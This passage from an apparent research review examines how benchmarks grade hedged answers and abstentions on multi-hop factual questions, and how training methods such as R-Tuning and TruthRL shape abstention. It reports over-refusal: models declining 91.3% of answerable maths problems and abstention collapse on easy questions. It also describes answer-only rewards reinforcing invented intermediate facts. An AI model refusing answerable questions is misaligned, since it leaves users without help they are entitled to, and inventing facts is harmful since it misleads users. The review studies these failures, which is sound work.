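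The table applies these rules, and those of three benchmarks from earlier sections, to the four replies. HopRefusalBench contains only defective questions, so its row shows only whether its rules would treat each reply as an answer. The KGHaluBench row assumes that the architect and the birthplace are two of the three requested facts, that the third is missing, and that the grader accepts that each reply is about the right building.

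| Benchmark | Hedged guess | Names the gap | Right city, invented architect | Right architect, no city | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, both versions | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct | Not attempted | A contradiction is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged" |
| AA-Omniscience | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | Correct | Not attempted | Not attempted if the model "explicitly states it does not know the answer" |
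| AbstentionBench | Abstention | Abstention | Correct answer | Abstention | Not an abstention if it answers "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty" |
| HopRefusalBench | Answer | Stopped too early | Answer | Stopped too early | An answer if it "discusses uncertainty but ultimately answers the question as valid" |
| KGHaluBench | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | An abstention if it "only gives generic disclaimers without including the required details" |

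None of these rules gives more credit for saying that the architect is the unknown step than for a bare "I don't know", although the longer reply is more useful. KGHaluBench gives the same single point to an honest abstention, an invented architect and a half-finished chain of steps.

AbstentionBench gives hedges the most credit. A model that added a strong warning to every answer would appear to abstain on every question, answerable or not. Its recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, would be perfect, though its precision would fall. But Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained when they shouldn't.

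#### Small changes in wording

In SimpleQA, a hedged answer is still graded correct if it is right and incorrect if it is wrong. One example in its instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives both names and adds that the model would have to double-check is correct. Partial answers earn no credit. "Malia" alone is incorrect, while a reply that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child counts as not attempted.

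The two versions of SimpleQA differ in how they grade replies that list several candidates. Under the original instructions, a list of possible pairs of names is incorrect, even when one pair is right. In the later version, Haas and colleagues count such a list as not attempted unless the model settles on one candidate, so that listing guesses can't earn credit.

They found the unclear cases by running the original grader ten times on each reply, with a lot of randomness, and reading the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these replies claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. Others were soft refusals. For example, a model had to say how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but the model replied that the series never gives an exact number. That reply could be an abstention or a false statement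 about the series. A reply that no record names the architect of the town hall would be ambiguous in the same way.

AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for partial answers, but it is for differences in precision, not unfinished chains. If the reference answer is 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is partly correct because it gives more detail than the reference. "Ida Lorenz" would get no partial credit as an answer to a question about a city. In another example from the instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues grade this as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. "I don't know, but it could have been Vienna" might therefore avoid the penalty that "Probably Vienna" would get.

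The word "hedging" can also mislead readers of published results. Haas and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 "hedged" on 64.5% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1.1%, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a "hedging rate". In both cases, the term refers to the share of questions graded as not attempted, which doesn't include answers like "Probably Vienna".

### What a final-answer grade misses

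The original SimpleQA instructions allow guesses only if the reply contains "no incorrect information", which should rule out a reply that names Karl Brenner. But the grader receives only the question, the reply and the reference answer "Graz", so it cannot detect that Brenner is invented. The revised version drops this condition and states that "only the direct answer matters".

That makes sense for most of its questions, which ask for a single fact. An automatic classifier labelled only 7.3% of the questions as needing several steps. On a multi-step question, the same rule gives full marks to an answer that names the wrong designer for the building.

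Grading can also miss an invented intermediate fact when the model declines to give a final answer. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience would both count "Karl Brenner designed the town hall of X, but I don't know where he was born" as not attempted, even though the name is made up and would mislead the user.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested whether a correct answer shows that a model used the intended steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one step and checked whether the model could still find the answer. On 790 questions from MuSiQue, the removal prevented a correct answer in only 27.4% of cases, averaged over several models, compared with 94.4% for rewritten versions of the same questions. In the 72.6% of cases where a model still answered the original question correctly, it may have remembered the missing fact, found a shorter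 path or guessed, so the correct answer doesn't show that it needed the supplied evidence for that step.

### Grading each step

One approach is to ask about each hop separately with the correct earlier answers filled in, as Gu and colleagues did in *Omanic*. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) does the same. A model that can't name the architect is still asked "Where was Ida Lorenz born?" This shows which fact the model is missing, but not how it handles the gap when it answers the whole question, for example whether it would abstain or make up a name such as Karl Brenner.

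To find an invented step, the grader has to grade the steps in the reply. For questions with documents, *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) requires the reply to contain a plan, the documents it relies on, the reasoning and a correct answer. The plan, documents and reasoning must also agree with one another and with the evidence. For questions without documents, the grader needs a reference chain such as "town hall of X, Ida Lorenz, Graz".

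With that chain, a grader could record the architect and the city separately. For each, it would note whether the reply gives the right value, gives a wrong one or leaves it out. The four replies would then all get different grades:

| Reply | Architect | City |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged guess | Left out | Wrong |
| Names the gap | Left out | Left out |
| Right city, invented architect | Wrong | Right |
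| Right architect, no city | Right | Left out |

A bare "I don't know" would still get the same grade as an abstention that says which step the model doesn't know, so the grader also has to check the stated reason, as Xie and colleagues do for unanswerable questions. For the town hall question, the correct reason is that the model doesn't know the architect. To confirm this, the grader would have to ask the model "Who designed the town hall of X?" in a separate conversation.

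#### When leaving a fact out counts as an error

KGHaluBench shows why "wrong" and "left out" need separate grades. It checks every requested fact and marks missing ones as incorrect. If Lorenz's birthplace is one of those facts, a model that admits it doesn't know the birthplace gets the same score as one that invents it. Both answers also raise the benchmark's hallucination rate for facts, although only the invented birthplace is a hallucination.

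Giving one point for abstaining has a large effect on scores. A model that knows the subject and has a chance q of getting each of the three facts right scores 3q points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever q is above one-third. If it might describe the wrong subject, q needs to be higher than that.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of replies, and got about half of the facts in those replies right. Llama scored 28.9% overall and Gemma scored 19.5%. Abstentions account for the whole gap. Llama abstained on 31.2% of questions and Gemma on 2.5%, and each abstention earned one of three possible points, so Llama's extra abstentions added about 9.6 percentage points to its score. The credit seems deserved here, since Gemma described the wrong subject in 58.7% of its replies and Llama in 30.0%.

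#### The cost of checking more

Reference chains take work to build and can contain errors. To check theirs, Gu and colleagues use a rubric that requires reviewers to compare every claim in the combined question with the original single-hop data. A chain scores poorly if, for example, one step yields "11 years" and the next calculates with 12. Reviewers must also look for clues that give away the answer and try to answer the question without the intermediate hops.

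A model can also reach an answer by more than one legitimate route. A local newspaper might have mentioned "the Graz-born architect of the town hall" without naming her. A model that learned this could answer "Graz" in one step, and a grader that required the name Ida Lorenz would wrongly reject the answer. Graders should therefore penalize leaving out the architect's name less than giving a false one.

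The models that act as judges add further errors:

- In KGHaluBench, the fact checker agreed with people 87.7% of the time. If its errors are independent, it judges all three facts in a reply correctly only about 67% of the time (0.877³).
- The filter that checks whether a reply describes the right subject agreed with people 78% of the time at the setting Robertson and colleagues preferred.
- In AbstentionBench, 14% of the replies that the judge labelled as abstentions weren't, and it missed 17% of the real ones. The judge also sees whether the model was supposed to abstain, which could influence its verdict.
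- In HopRefusalBench, the judge recognised only 55% of the abstentions that a human reviewer attributed to failure on a sound step. "I don't know who designed the town hall" is that kind of reply. The sample was small, with 86 replies in total.

By comparison, Wei and colleagues found only two disagreements when they read 300 SimpleQA grades. Deciding whether a short answer matches "Graz" is much easier than deciding why a model stopped.

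Benchmarks also differ in how they handle failures by the judge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records a question as not attempted if the judge doesn't produce a valid grade, which makes a technical failure look like caution by the model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* has a separate "unknown" grade for replies the judge is unsure about, and averages three grades for each reply. The Chinese benchmark takes a majority vote among three judge models. If each were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but different models can make the same mistakes.

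### Should a hedge earn credit?

The case for hedging is that a user can do more with an uncertain answer than with none, as long as the doubt is genuine. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this faithful uncertainty. It measures a model's confidence by how often repeated samples avoid contradicting a claim, and uses a judge model to rate how decisive the wording sounds. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of a claim is in essence:

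faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that states everything without hedging (a decisiveness of 1) would therefore score about 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is only somewhat more faithful than if they never hedged.

In the earlier example, the model answered "Vienna" in eight of ten sampled runs, so "Probably Vienna" would be a faithful hedge. It would also be wrong, and it would hide that no architect came up more than three times. The measure applies to each claim separately, so a faithful reply that named Karl Brenner would have to express much more doubt about him than about Vienna. Faithful wording would therefore reveal the weak step only if the reply mentioned the architect.

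The case against giving credit for hedged answers is that a model could attach "I'm not certain" to every guess to avoid being penalized for its errors. This works if the grader gives a hedged guess a point when it is right and counts it as an abstention when it is wrong. The expected score is then the chance that the guess is right, so guessing always scores better than abstaining, as it does under plain accuracy. SimpleQA prevents this by ignoring the hedge whether the guess is right or wrong. The thought-experiment example in AA-Omniscience prevents it by giving no credit even though one of the candidates is right. An inconsistent grader could still reward guessing by accident.

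A grader could also score the degree of doubt:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

A hedged answer can be penalized by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "probably" means 80%, the penalty for "Probably Vienna" is 0.64 when it is wrong and 0.04 when it is right, while the penalty for a flat "Vienna" is 1 or 0. A model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true confidence, so it gains nothing by bluffing or by hedging every answer. However, "probably" has no agreed numerical value. A model could state a percentage instead, but Wei and colleagues found that models asked to do so consistently overstated their confidence, although higher percentages did go with higher accuracy.

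#### Do the words track accuracy?

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares the wording of answers with their accuracy for two models, a Qwen and a Llama. Both models were part of a system whose answers include a claim from the model's own knowledge, introduced with words like "as far as I know". The table shows how often that claim was correct, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
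|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% (626) | 70.9% (1,025) |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% (120) | 51.2% (484) |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% (99) | 30.0% (237) |
| No such words | 58.7% (1,758) | 61.1% (712) |

For both models, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. But judging by the figures, only about 14% of Qwen's wrong answers and 41% of Llama's contained an expression of doubt. Expressions of doubt were therefore informative, but their absence was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. The system's numerical confidence was much better calibrated, with an average error of about 1 to 5 percentage points, so the wording left out much of the information about uncertainty that the system could have given the reader.

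Earlier studies also found too little hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) surveys them and describes models that favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. In one study, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, so a model may say less about its uncertainty when the user most needs to know about it.

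#### What readers do with a hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how people respond to hedges from an AI partner in a shared task. When researchers placed hedges only on the partner's mistakes, people accepted 34% of those mistakes, down from 59% without hedges. Their acceptance of correct contributions fell slightly, from 79% to 74%.

The results were worse when the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty. It hedged on 42 contributions, 29 wrong and 13 right. People accepted 41% of the hedged mistakes instead of 57%, a drop that could be due to chance, but their acceptance of the hedged correct contributions fell from 87% to 49%. If people rated each contribution equally often, the hedges stopped them from accepting about as many correct contributions as wrong ones (13 × 0.37 against 29 × 0.16). People also accepted slightly more of the mistakes without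 a hedge, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because they took the missing warning as a sign of confidence.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models, so leaving hedges out also has a drawback. The collaborative task is only a rough guide to factual questions, where a reader can look up a doubtful claim before accepting it. Being able to check is a reason for the model to say which step it is unsure of. "I'm not sure who designed the town hall" gives the reader a fact to check, while "Probably Vienna" doesn't show which step is uncertain.

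## Can models be trained to stop at a step they do not know?

Training can make a model abstain much more often when it lacks a fact, but the model then also declines some questions it would have got right. In one test without documents, training that penalised wrong answers cut Llama 3.1 8B's errors on MuSiQue from 65% of questions to 16%, while its right answers fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. Several other studies used multi-hop questions, but the usual rewards don't show which hop the model got wrong.

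### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each training question, a grader gives each reply a score (the reward), and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), almost all successful training of reasoning models uses a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

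When training rewards only the final answer, "I don't know" and "Vienna" both get no reward as replies to the town hall question, just as they get no credit under accuracy scoring. If another reply happens to be "Graz", the correct answer, training makes that reply more likely and abstaining less likely, even if the model reached it through the invented Karl Brenner. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) raises the same concern, that an answer-only reward may not distinguish sound reasoning from a shortcut.

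This reward can also discourage good searches. *S³-R1* (2026) points out that a model might run three perfect searches, fail to combine the results, and receive no reward for the searches.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

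After training, every model abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Two were maths sets, and the third had 1,032 factual questions from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. On one of the maths sets, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The models hadn't abstained much even before training.

To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the changes had worked, so some of the training labels were wrong. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture.

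| Model | Abstains on unanswerable maths | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 25% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 11% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 23% → 22% |

The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Accuracy on other answerable maths tests mostly fell by five points or less, though one model lost ten points on a set of 40 competition problems.

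The 99% on factual questions is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues didn't test any factual questions that have answers. The model may have learned to decline factual questions in general. Shi and colleagues also didn't test any multi-hop factual questions.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a newer method for flawed questions, ranks asking for the missing detail first, giving a conditional answer second and abstaining last. If X has two town halls, asking which one the user means is more helpful than saying "I don't know".

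However, these rewards depend on whether the question has an answer, not on whether the model knows it. The town hall question has an answer, so Shi and colleagues' scheme would give "I don't know" a 0, the same as "Vienna". In the training Gu and colleagues designed for their "check first" approach, a model loses a point for abstaining on a well-defined question but nothing for answering it wrongly. That makes sense for a maths problem, where the text contains everything the model needs, but on a closed-book question it would encourage the model to make up the architect's name.

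### Training on the model's own gaps

An older approach fits the training data to what the particular model knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then trained it on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they asked each question ten times and added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most, as measured by entropy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) still uses R-Tuning as a comparison and counts "I am unsure" as an abstention.

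Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. On multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on one set of factual questions from new domains, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1). R-Tuning did better on average in an experiment that combined five datasets, including the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA. However, "I am unsure" applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether the model doubts the architect or the birthplace.

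#### When facts can come from memory or documents

A model given retrieved passages can get a fact from them or from its own memory. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model could answer from memory and whether the passages contained the answer. They built 10,000 pairs of replies and trained models to prefer one reply in each pair.

| Answer in memory? | Answer in passages? | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
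|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with the misleading passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers; the correct answer |

In the last row, even the correct answer is rejected, because without evidence it could only be a lucky guess. When the researchers left out the questions in that row, the model never learned to abstain.

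They tested the method on three sets of general-knowledge questions, none of them multi-hop. A model based on Llama 2 7B, which had never abstained before, now did so on 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer. The share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 46.2% to 65.5%. But 38% of its abstentions were on questions that at least one source could answer, and the share of all such questions it got right fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. A Llama 3 8B model improved on this last measure, from 60.9% to 64.5%.

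The same recipe could teach a model to abstain on chains it can answer. Suppose a passage names Ida Lorenz as the architect, and the model remembers that she was born in Graz. The passages don't contain the answer, and the model can't reach it from memory alone, so the question would fall into the last row. Training would reject "Graz", even though the model could work it out by combining the passage with its memory. Sorting each hop separately would avoid this.

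### Giving abstentions their own reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a two-way reward that also gives −1 to abstentions. They trained the models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and other datasets, including the multi-hop sets HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows the results when the models were given no documents.

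| Model and training | HotpotQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | MuSiQue: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 34.0% | 53.9% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 64.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 40.2% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 33.2% | 18.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 24.6% | 60.7% | 14.7% | 7.9% | 76.7% | 15.4% |
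| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way reward | 34.1% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 13.2% | 84.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 22.5% | 12.7% | 64.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 91.1% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention and increased wrong answers, so the hallucination tax also applies to multi-hop factual questions. On MuSiQue, Llama's share of right answers was 8 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way reward, and its share of wrong answers was 68 points lower. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses.

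Even so, both models had a negative net score on MuSiQue with the three-way reward (about −8 and −2), so they would have done better by declining every question. When Llama answered, it was right only 34% of the time (8.2 ÷ 24.2), but answering improves the expected score under this reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Llama had learned to abstain often, but it was still overconfident about the questions it answered. When given documents, both models scored about −1.

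Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but raised abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7% and lowered the net score from 37.2 to 34.7. A reward of −0.5 increased wrong answers to 26.9%.

### A chain that is 40% likely to be right

Suppose a model has a 44% chance of naming the town hall's architect correctly and a 90% chance of then giving the right birthplace. The whole chain is therefore about 40% likely to be right. Under the three-way reward, answering earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points and abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain.

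To see what training would teach the model, suppose it writes 12 replies, of which four are right, six are wrong and two are abstentions. The method compares each reply with the rest of its group:

push = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive push makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Reply | Number of replies | Push, two-way reward | Push, three-way reward |
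|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | +1.41 | +1.30 |
| Wrong | 6 | −0.71 | −0.93 |
| Abstention | 2 | −0.71 | +0.19 |

With the three-way reward, training slightly encourages abstentions instead of discouraging them. But if all 12 replies name a city, there is no abstention to reinforce.

The model gets no signal about which step failed, because a single reward applies to the whole reply. "Ida Lorenz, who was born in Linz" gets −1, so training discourages the correct name along with the wrong city. "Karl Brenner, who was born in Graz" gets +1, so training reinforces the invented architect. An abstention that names the architect as the missing fact gets 0, the same as a bare "I don't know".

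*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with how often the model's attempts succeed. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. These values fit the formula 1 − 2p, where p is the chance of success, so a model with a 40% chance would get +0.2 for abstaining. At that chance, the gap between abstaining and answering doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points. The break-even point is still 50%, however, and the reward still applies to the chain as a whole.

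#### Signals for individual steps

Other recent methods do reward individual steps, mostly in systems that search for documents. *S³-R1* averages the score for the final answer with the share of the necessary documents that the model found, so a model that finds one of two documents and answers wrongly scores 0.25 instead of 0. *StepGap* adds 0.10 when a model runs a new search after a checker has found a gap, and 0.15 when it retracts a contradicted claim. It subtracts 0.15 when the model ignores the problem. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents for three multi-hop datasets and uses a judge model to grade both the final answer and the citations at intermediate steps. Closed-book training would need a reference answer for each hop instead.

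*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward. On a multi-hop question, the stopping point could show which fact the model is missing, for example if it stopped right after "The architect of the town hall of X was".

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues don't train the model to abstain. It always answers and states its confidence, and the reward subtracts the squared confidence penalty from the score for correctness:

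reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is 40% likely to be right, a model that states 40% confidence gets an average reward of 0.16, while one that states 90% gets −0.09. When the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance. Training therefore rewards the model both for being right more often and for stating its true confidence. The operator can later set a confidence threshold below which the system replies "I don't know".

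The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with both, one or neither of its two supporting paragraphs, so many questions lacked the information for at least one step. The trained model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct, and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37.

The model still could not reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained only to be correct. The probability that the latter model assigned to the words of its own answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, but was badly calibrated.

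The calibration also transferred only partly. On six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained only for correctness but seven times the error on HotpotQA. The confidence covers only the final answer.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

The clearest case of over-refusal comes from a version of R-Tuning that Wei and colleagues used for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, trained the model to reply "I don't know". A model trained this way on CRAG declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% without the training. It had apparently learned to decline questions in general. With the three-way reward, the model declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

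Rewards that penalise errors can also teach a model to decline questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard single-hop questions and tested it on 500 separate questions from the easy group. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer.

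On hard questions, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering, so training can make the model less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. When researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median chance of answering stayed at 100%.

Recovery is difficult because a model that almost never answers rarely earns a reward for a right answer. Developers often include a penalty that discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, but this weakens too. Both forces are proportional to

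P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that the model answers. At P = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at P = 0.001 it is only about 0.001. A 7B model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

The collapse happens only when the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the reward's break-even point. Che and colleagues suggest that the questions used for TruthRL may have been easy enough to avoid this. Closed-book MuSiQue questions are probably too hard, since no model in the table above got more than 16.4% of them right. Training directly on hard chains may therefore carry a high risk of collapse, though none of these studies tested that.

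Raising the penalty for errors may not work as intended either. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the wrong reply a training signal of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 3. When abstentions are this common, a penalty of 3, meant to make the model answer only if it is at least 75% confident, requires only 50% confidence.

Che and colleagues recommend that models always answer during training and report their confidence. This follows Damani and colleagues' method but gives correctness more weight in the reward. With equal weights, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right. When that chance is near zero, raising it barely increases the reward, so the model has little incentive to improve on its hardest questions. With the heavier weight, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share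 of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its activations, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well if the model stated its confidence in words.

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but they also have drawbacks. The activation-based policy from Nguyen and colleagues reduced unnecessary abstentions but allowed more unsupported answers on MuSiQue. Comparing direct and decomposed answers takes several times as many tokens.

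### Looking facts up in a fixed structure

*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LatWeave. A language model reads documents in advance and stores their facts in a fixed structure, each with its source text. When a question arrives, a language model translates it into a series of lookups, and ordinary software carries them out, so no language model writes the answer. For the town hall question, the software would look up the architect and then the architect's birthplace. If the structure contains no architect for the hall, the software stops. It can't make up a name such as Karl Brenner, and the failed lookup shows which step failed.

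However, LatWeave abstains far too often on open text. Ren and colleagues tested it on 130 questions from IIRC, written by people who hadn't seen all the relevant documents. It declined 34 of the 35 unanswerable questions, but it also declined 93 of the 95 answerable ones and got only one right. For 39 of the answerable questions, the answer was in the structure but the lookup didn't find it, so an abstention doesn't always mean that the fact is missing.

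LatWeave answered 2.5% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 13.6% for a language model that searched the same documents. On HotpotQA, the figures were 16.9% and 46.8%. Nearly half of the MuSiQue chains failed at the first hop. Part of the difficulty is extracting facts consistently. In one attempt, the language model gave the single relation "educated at" 1,017 different names.

LatWeave did much better with a complete database. On 39,093 questions of one to three hops, its results included a correct answer 99.8% of the time, and this rate hardly fell on longer chains. It would suit the town hall question if someone had already entered Austrian buildings, their architects and the architects' birthplaces in a database. Without one, LatWeave misses many answers that a language model could find in the same documents, as well as any answer that requires a calculation, such as the architect's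 age when the hall opened.
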